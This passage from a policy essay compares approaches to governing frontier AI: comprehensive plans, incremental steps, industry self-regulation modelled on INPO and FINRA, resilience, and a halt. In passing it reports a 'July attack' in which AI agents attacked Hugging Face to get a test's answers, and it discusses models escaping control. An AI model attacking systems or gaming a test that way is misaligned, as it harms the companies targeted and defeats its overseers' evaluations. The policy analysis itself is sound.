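These are good arguments, but they don't all require a comprehensive plan. Checks on orders for synthetic DNA would be useful even in a country that never audited an AI company. *The people building the most powerful AI are telling us to slow* (Carson, 2026) asks for just three things: compulsory incident reports that cover internal tests, guaranteed access for auditors, and binding standards for high-risk internal evaluations. Carson, who heads Americans for Responsible Innovation, objects that METR and Redwood Research could investigate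 the July attack only at OpenAI's discretion and within limits OpenAI set. A short list of measures that support one another may bring much of the benefit of a full plan, and a legislature is more likely to pass it.

### How far the United States carried out its cybersecurity plans

A comprehensive plan is worth the effort only if the government carries it out. The best-documented precedent is the U.S. Cyberspace Solarium Commission, which Congress created to develop a cybersecurity strategy. In March 2020 the commission published 82 recommendations, and a successor project has tracked them every year. *2025 Annual Report on Implementation* (Ma, 2025) counts a recommendation as fully implemented once the government has passed a law, issued an executive order or taken other definitive action.

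| Year | Fully implemented | Out of 82 |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 22% | 18 |
| 2022 | 30.5% | 25 |
| 2023 | 40.2% | 33 |
| 2024 | 47.6% | 39 |
| 2025 | 35.4% | 29 |

From 2021 to 2024 the government completed about seven recommendations a year. The total completed then fell by ten in one year, although another 28 were close to completion. Ma blames cuts to staff and budgets, a lack of stable leadership, and the new administration's different priorities. For example, the Biden administration had re-established a centre that combined intelligence on cyber threats. The director of national intelligence closed it in August 2025, which ended monthly classified briefings for companies that run critical infrastructure.

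The project also campaigns for the recommendations it tracks, and its count gives a minor change the same weight as a new agency. The figures for the Biden administration's own cybersecurity strategy look better. In 2024 Harry Coker, then the national cyber director, announced that agencies had finished 33 of 36 initiatives on time, according to GovCIO Media's *White House Touts Cyber Strategy Implementation Successes*. But the government had chosen those tasks itself, and finishing them on time doesn't prove that any network became safer. GAO found that the strategy lacked full cost estimates and measures of results, and it records that in August 2025 officials still expected to supply the missing measures in a 2026 update.

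A government can carry out much of a comprehensive plan, but this takes years and the next administration can undo the work. Separate measures would have been just as easy to undo. Whether a measure is written into law probably matters more, since the post of national cyber director, which Congress created by law, survived the change of president. However, Ma reports that the director can review other agencies' cybersecurity budgets but has no authority to align their spending.

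### One step at a time

The classic argument against comprehensive planning is *The Science of "Muddling Through"*, a 1959 article by the political scientist Charles Lindblom. The University of Utah's *"Muddling Through"?* describes the two methods Lindblom compared. Under the comprehensive method, officials first settle their goals, then consider every important factor and choose the best means. Under the stepwise method, they choose goals and means together. They compare a few policies, knowingly ignore some possible outcomes, then repeat the process.

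Lindblom thought that officials could not really follow the comprehensive method on a complex problem, because they lack the information and do not agree on what they value. Small steps let them correct a mistake before it becomes serious. By Lindblom's standard, a policy is good if people with different aims can agree on it. The coalition's September request to the Senate fits this standard well, since members with very different concerns signed it.

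In a 1979 article quoted in *Skilled Muddling* (2024), Lindblom argued that officials usually do better by taking small steps more skilfully, and should rarely abandon the method. Bendor (2013), in *A Model of Muddling Through*, modelled the theory mathematically and confirmed that, under certain conditions, it helps to attack a problem repeatedly and to have several decision-makers work on it. In a later review, *Incrementalism*, Bendor found that people in many fields use Lindblom's individual techniques, but hardly anyone uses them as a complete strategy. People often combine the techniques with a search for the best option, which is part of the comprehensive method.

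The stepwise method suits AI because knowledge of the risks changes quickly and some of the necessary tests do not exist yet. But Yehezkel Dror, another policy scholar, replied to Lindblom in 1964 that small steps work only if existing policy is broadly satisfactory and the problem stays much the same. Neither condition holds for frontier AI. Some mistakes also cannot be corrected, such as releasing a dangerous open model.

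Officials also need to know how one step turned out before they take the next. The United States has added measures one at a time but kept its framework for model reviews secret, so Congress and the states can't learn much from it. A skilled follower of Lindblom would probably start with incident reports and published evaluations, because they improve later decisions.

### Existing law and the states

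Some people think a country already has most of the laws it needs to deal with AI. Computer crime law applies to break-ins, consumer law applies to deception, and courts can award damages for harm. Under this approach, regulators work in fields they already know, and legislators do not have to guess what AI will be like in five years. But these laws mostly apply after someone has suffered harm, and they rarely give an official the right to inspect a test environment beforehand.

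The Cato Institute has proposed building on existing agencies. Congress would charter several private evaluation bodies, each supervised by an agency that already understands the danger being tested. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) might supervise the one for hacking, and the health department the one for biology. The federal testing centre would set a minimum standard for them all. Competition might improve the tests, and one body's blind spot would not affect every assessment. But the plan depends on agencies having enough money and staff, and Ma reports that the White House proposed to cut CISA's budget by nearly 17% and its workforce by about a third. No existing agency is an obvious choice to supervise tests for loss of control, either.

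The case for state laws goes back to a 1932 dissent by Supreme Court Justice Louis Brandeis, who argued that one state can try a new policy without risk to the rest of the country. Legislators have already learned something useful from California's SB 53, which did not cover the July attack. But the Illinois and New York laws had the same gap, so the three laws differed too little to show which definition of an incident works best. Brandeis's argument also assumes that a failed experiment harms only the state that tried it, but a model that escapes in California can attack a company anywhere.

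### Industry first, with the government behind it

In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, proposed an industry-funded body to set standards for frontier models and test them. He based the idea on FINRA, the private organisation that writes and enforces rules for American stockbrokers under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Kahn (2026), in *A FINRA for AI?*, explains that the new body's board would include independent experts and representatives of open-source developers. Companies would at first submit their models voluntarily, at least 30 days before release. If the tests proved effective, they could become compulsory for any model distributed in the United States. Microsoft's chief executive endorsed the idea, and even David Sacks, who generally opposes technology regulation, preferred it to direct government regulation.

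Supporters argue that a self-regulatory body could update its rules faster than a government agency and pay its staff market wages. Self-regulation has a mixed record in other industries.

The most encouraging example is nuclear power. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, American utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which inspects plants and shares the best practices it finds. Every American utility with a nuclear plant belongs to it. *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* (Camacho, 2026) quotes the chair of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission calling INPO's reviews "way more intrusive" than the commission's own. Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology estimated in 1998 that INPO's work had led to fewer unexpected shutdowns. An INPO executive puts the cost of recovering from even a simple emergency shutdown at about $10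 million, so avoiding shutdowns also saved the utilities money.

The United States has had no nuclear accident comparable to Three Mile Island since 1979, but INPO can't take all the credit, because the government also tightened its own oversight after that accident. GAO's *Nuclear Regulation* (1991) found that INPO had no legal authority over the utilities and was not meant to replace the regulator. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) describes INPO as an unusually effective case of self-regulation, and notes that the regulator can still revoke the licence of a company that resists. INPO once got a plant owner's top executives dismissed by leaking damaging information to the regulator. James Ellis, who ran INPO, wrote in slides for a talk that self-regulation is "not perfect and not sufficient". After the Deepwater Horizon spill, a White House commission considered a similar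 body for oil drilling, and the commission's co-chair wanted it in addition to strong federal regulation (Claims Journal, 2010).

INPO also had an advantage that an AI body would lack, because utilities believed that one accident could ruin them all and most did not compete for customers. AI companies share some of that fear, since the July attack led to demands for rules that would bind every developer. But they compete directly and may gain business from a rival's scandal. INPO itself now has trouble attracting newcomers. In April 2026, only one of the nine companies in a federal programme for new reactors belonged to INPO's scheme for suppliers.

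FINRA's record is less encouraging. Kahn reports that a former head of enforcement considered its fines too low, and that some large firms find it cheaper to pay them than to obey the rules. FINRA also gained the power to label high-risk brokers as "restricted" but labeled none in the first year. The consultancy SLCG had found at least 13 that deserved the label, though it advises law firms that sue over securities and so may be inclined to find fault.

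The Cato Institute draws a different lesson from the same industry. In 1934 Congress left stock exchanges largely to govern themselves, while the SEC held powers in reserve. By 1975 experience had exposed enough gaps that Congress gave the SEC much more control. More recently, a federal appeals court found that FINRA probably could not expel a member through a fast-track procedure before the SEC had reviewed the case. A private body that can ban a company's product needs government supervision to be lawful, but supervision brings back the delays that self-regulation was supposed to avoid.

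Yoshua Bengio, the AI researcher who chairs the *International AI Safety Report*, accepted the practical case for Hassabis's proposal but wanted independent audits and a clear timetable for making it mandatory. The histories of INPO and the SEC support this view, because in both industries the government had real power over companies that misbehaved. No similar power backs the September accord, which Basu summed up as telling companies to police themselves.

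Self-regulation also covers only those who join. *Beyond Training* (2026) points out that an industry body cannot reach companies outside it or people who modify open models for themselves. It suggests that self-regulation may be the best arrangement for one task, keeping models' written reasoning readable so that monitors can detect trouble. This is plausible because developers decide how to train their models.

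### Resilience and institutions

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, argue for more effort to help society withstand AI's effects. They build on *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute in which Narayanan and Kapoor compared AI to electricity and the internet. They regard AI as transformative and expect it to keep improving quickly. But they think the slowness of people and organisations to change will limit the pace of its effects more than the technology will.

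They also expect highly capable models to remain widely available, so a country can't rely only on training models to behave well or on keeping them away from dangerous people. Kapoor and colleagues call resilience the most neglected defence and want it to become central. They value existing institutions as a source of stability but think these institutions need serious reform. In medicine, for example, AI may speed up drug discovery while clinical trials remain slow, so they would ask how regulators could make trials faster and more efficient.

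The July attack partly supports this position. Hugging Face stopped the agents with its own defences, whereas no standard, audit or government test had prevented the attack. A hospital that installs security updates promptly is safer whichever model an attacker uses. But Hugging Face had skilled staff, and the agents were only trying to get the answers to a test. Defences against an engineered disease would also take much longer to prepare.

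Resilience can be combined with the other approaches, and Kapoor and colleagues support a broad range of defences. They disagree with most advocates of a safety strategy about what should get money and attention first. A strategy that dealt only with developers would fail by their standards, even if every part of it worked.

### Stopping or limiting development

Advocates of a halt doubt that any of these measures can make the most advanced systems safe. In their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argue that developers produce a model's goals indirectly through training, rather than designing them, and cannot reliably tell what those goals will be. They add that engineers in other fields learn from their failures, but nobody would get a second attempt if a system more intelligent than people escaped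 control. They therefore want an international agreement to ban the development of such systems and monitor the chips that could train them.

Others ask for less than a comprehensive strategy. *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes Team Human, a public campaign for an international agreement to slow AI down. The Council on Foreign Relations reports that on 12 September the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceX and Google DeepMind publicly agreed that the industry needed to pace development. They wanted time for safety and security controls to catch up, so they still expected those controls to work.

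METR's October review of Anthropic is some of the best evidence for the view that audits are not enough. METR concluded that people are safe mainly because the models' abilities are limited. If so, more capable models may remove that protection before auditors notice. But the case for a permanent ban depends partly on better audits being impossible, which the review does not show.

The White House objects that slowing down would give China an advantage. In July the Chinese developer Moonshot released Kimi K3, which almost matched the best models from OpenAI and Anthropic much sooner than many had expected, according to Kahn. The White House's objection is a serious one to an American halt but a weaker one to an agreement that also binds China. Governments could check compliance to some extent, because training a frontier model takes a huge number of chips in large data centres. These checks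 would become less reliable if better methods let companies train dangerous models with far fewer chips.

### How fast is the danger growing, and can anyone measure it?

Much of the disagreement depends on how fast the dangers grow and how fast governments can act. In about a year, AI models went from failing all of the British institute's expert-level hacking exercises to passing most of them. The American government needed three years to complete 21 more of the Solarium Commission's recommendations. If other dangers grow as quickly as hacking ability, a country will act too late if it waits for the results of each small step or spends three years negotiating a perfect plan.

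Kapoor and colleagues have evidence of slower progress in one important area. They gave frontier agents open-ended AI research to do, and expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the resulting papers. The team sees a growing gap between how well AI does such work and how well it does tasks whose answers a computer can check. This is good evidence that those agents could not yet replace researchers, but AI may already be speeding up research in other ways, as Britain's AI Security Institute warned the prime minister in November.

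Loss of control is harder to measure than hacking, and people draw opposite conclusions from this. A follower of Lindblom would hesitate to write detailed rules for a danger that nobody can measure, while Yudkowsky and Soares would refuse to build the system. Better tests would narrow this dispute, but until they exist somebody has to decide whether the developer must prove that a model is safe or the government must prove that it is dangerous.

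### Do early rules harden into bad ones?

American experience with executive action suggests a danger that policies will not last. Executive Order 14110 lasted less than 15 months, and the Solarium Commission's recommendations lost ground as soon as a new administration arrived. The European Commission proposed to postpone part of the AI Act before that part had taken effect. Critics of early regulation fear the opposite, that a country will be stuck with rules it wrote before it understood the problem.

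Statutes last longer, and so do their mistakes. The gap in SB 53 remains until California's legislature closes it, and the 1934 arrangement for stock exchanges lasted about four decades before Congress made major changes. A law can reduce this problem by setting the duty itself and letting an agency update the technical thresholds, and by requiring a review by a fixed date. The University of Utah similarly advises people who follow Lindblom to build measures of success and review dates into a programme, and to keep future options open.

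### Who would capture the process?

Large companies could influence a single national plan, a private regulator or a dozen separate agencies. The Council on Foreign Relations warns that AI companies often pay the organisations that review them, and attract those organisations' staff with better pay. It proposes that companies give money to an independent non-profit, which would fund the reviewers.

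*Adapting Financial Regulation's Institutional Model for Frontier AI* defends industry bodies by arguing that AI companies already have enormous influence through private lobbying, and that a formal body would at least give outsiders a recognised role. Conservatives are divided on such bodies. The Washington Examiner's *Trump's FINRA for AI sounds odd* (2026) supports the idea, but a year earlier the same publication published an argument for abolishing FINRA and similar bodies as unaccountable.

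Keeping companies at a distance also limits the government's access to expertise. A rule against hiring anyone from the industry would exclude many of the people who best understand frontier models. Kahn reports that the administration replaced its first choice to lead the federal testing centre because he had once worked for Anthropic. The next director resigned after about three months.

The dispute over whether to have one regulator or several is partly about which form of capture is worse. A company that wins over a single regulator gains influence over every rule, while having several regulators lets it look for the most lenient. The nuclear industry funds a private oversight body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), but INPO is strict, so industry funding does not make leniency inevitable. Strictness seems to depend more on whether members suffer from one another's failures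 and whether a regulator can punish those who ignore the private body.

### Facts and values

Evidence could settle or at least narrow the disputes about speed, measurement, bad rules and capture. For example, if several years of incident reports showed few serious failures despite much greater use of AI, that would weaken the case for a halt. If auditors repeatedly missed problems that later caused harm, that would weaken the case for relying on audits.

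Other disagreements would remain even with perfect information. Suppose a year's delay would cause 100,000 deaths because new medicines arrived later, but would reduce by one in 10,000 the chance of a disaster that killed a billion people. The expected number of deaths is the same either way. Two people who accept every figure can still choose differently, because one thinks avoiding a global disaster matters more and the other gives priority to patients who are already ill.

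According to Lawfare, 80% of American adults want the government to regulate AI safety even if progress is slower. This is strong evidence that the public would accept some slowdown, but it doesn't show how much they would accept or which of these approaches they would choose.

People also disagree about who should have the power to decide. A libertarian may accept more risk to avoid giving officials control over a new technology, while someone else may find it intolerable for a private company to impose even a small risk on people who never agreed to it. The argument about China involves both a factual question about how quickly Chinese developers would overtake a slower American industry and a value judgment about how much danger Americans should accept to stay ahead.
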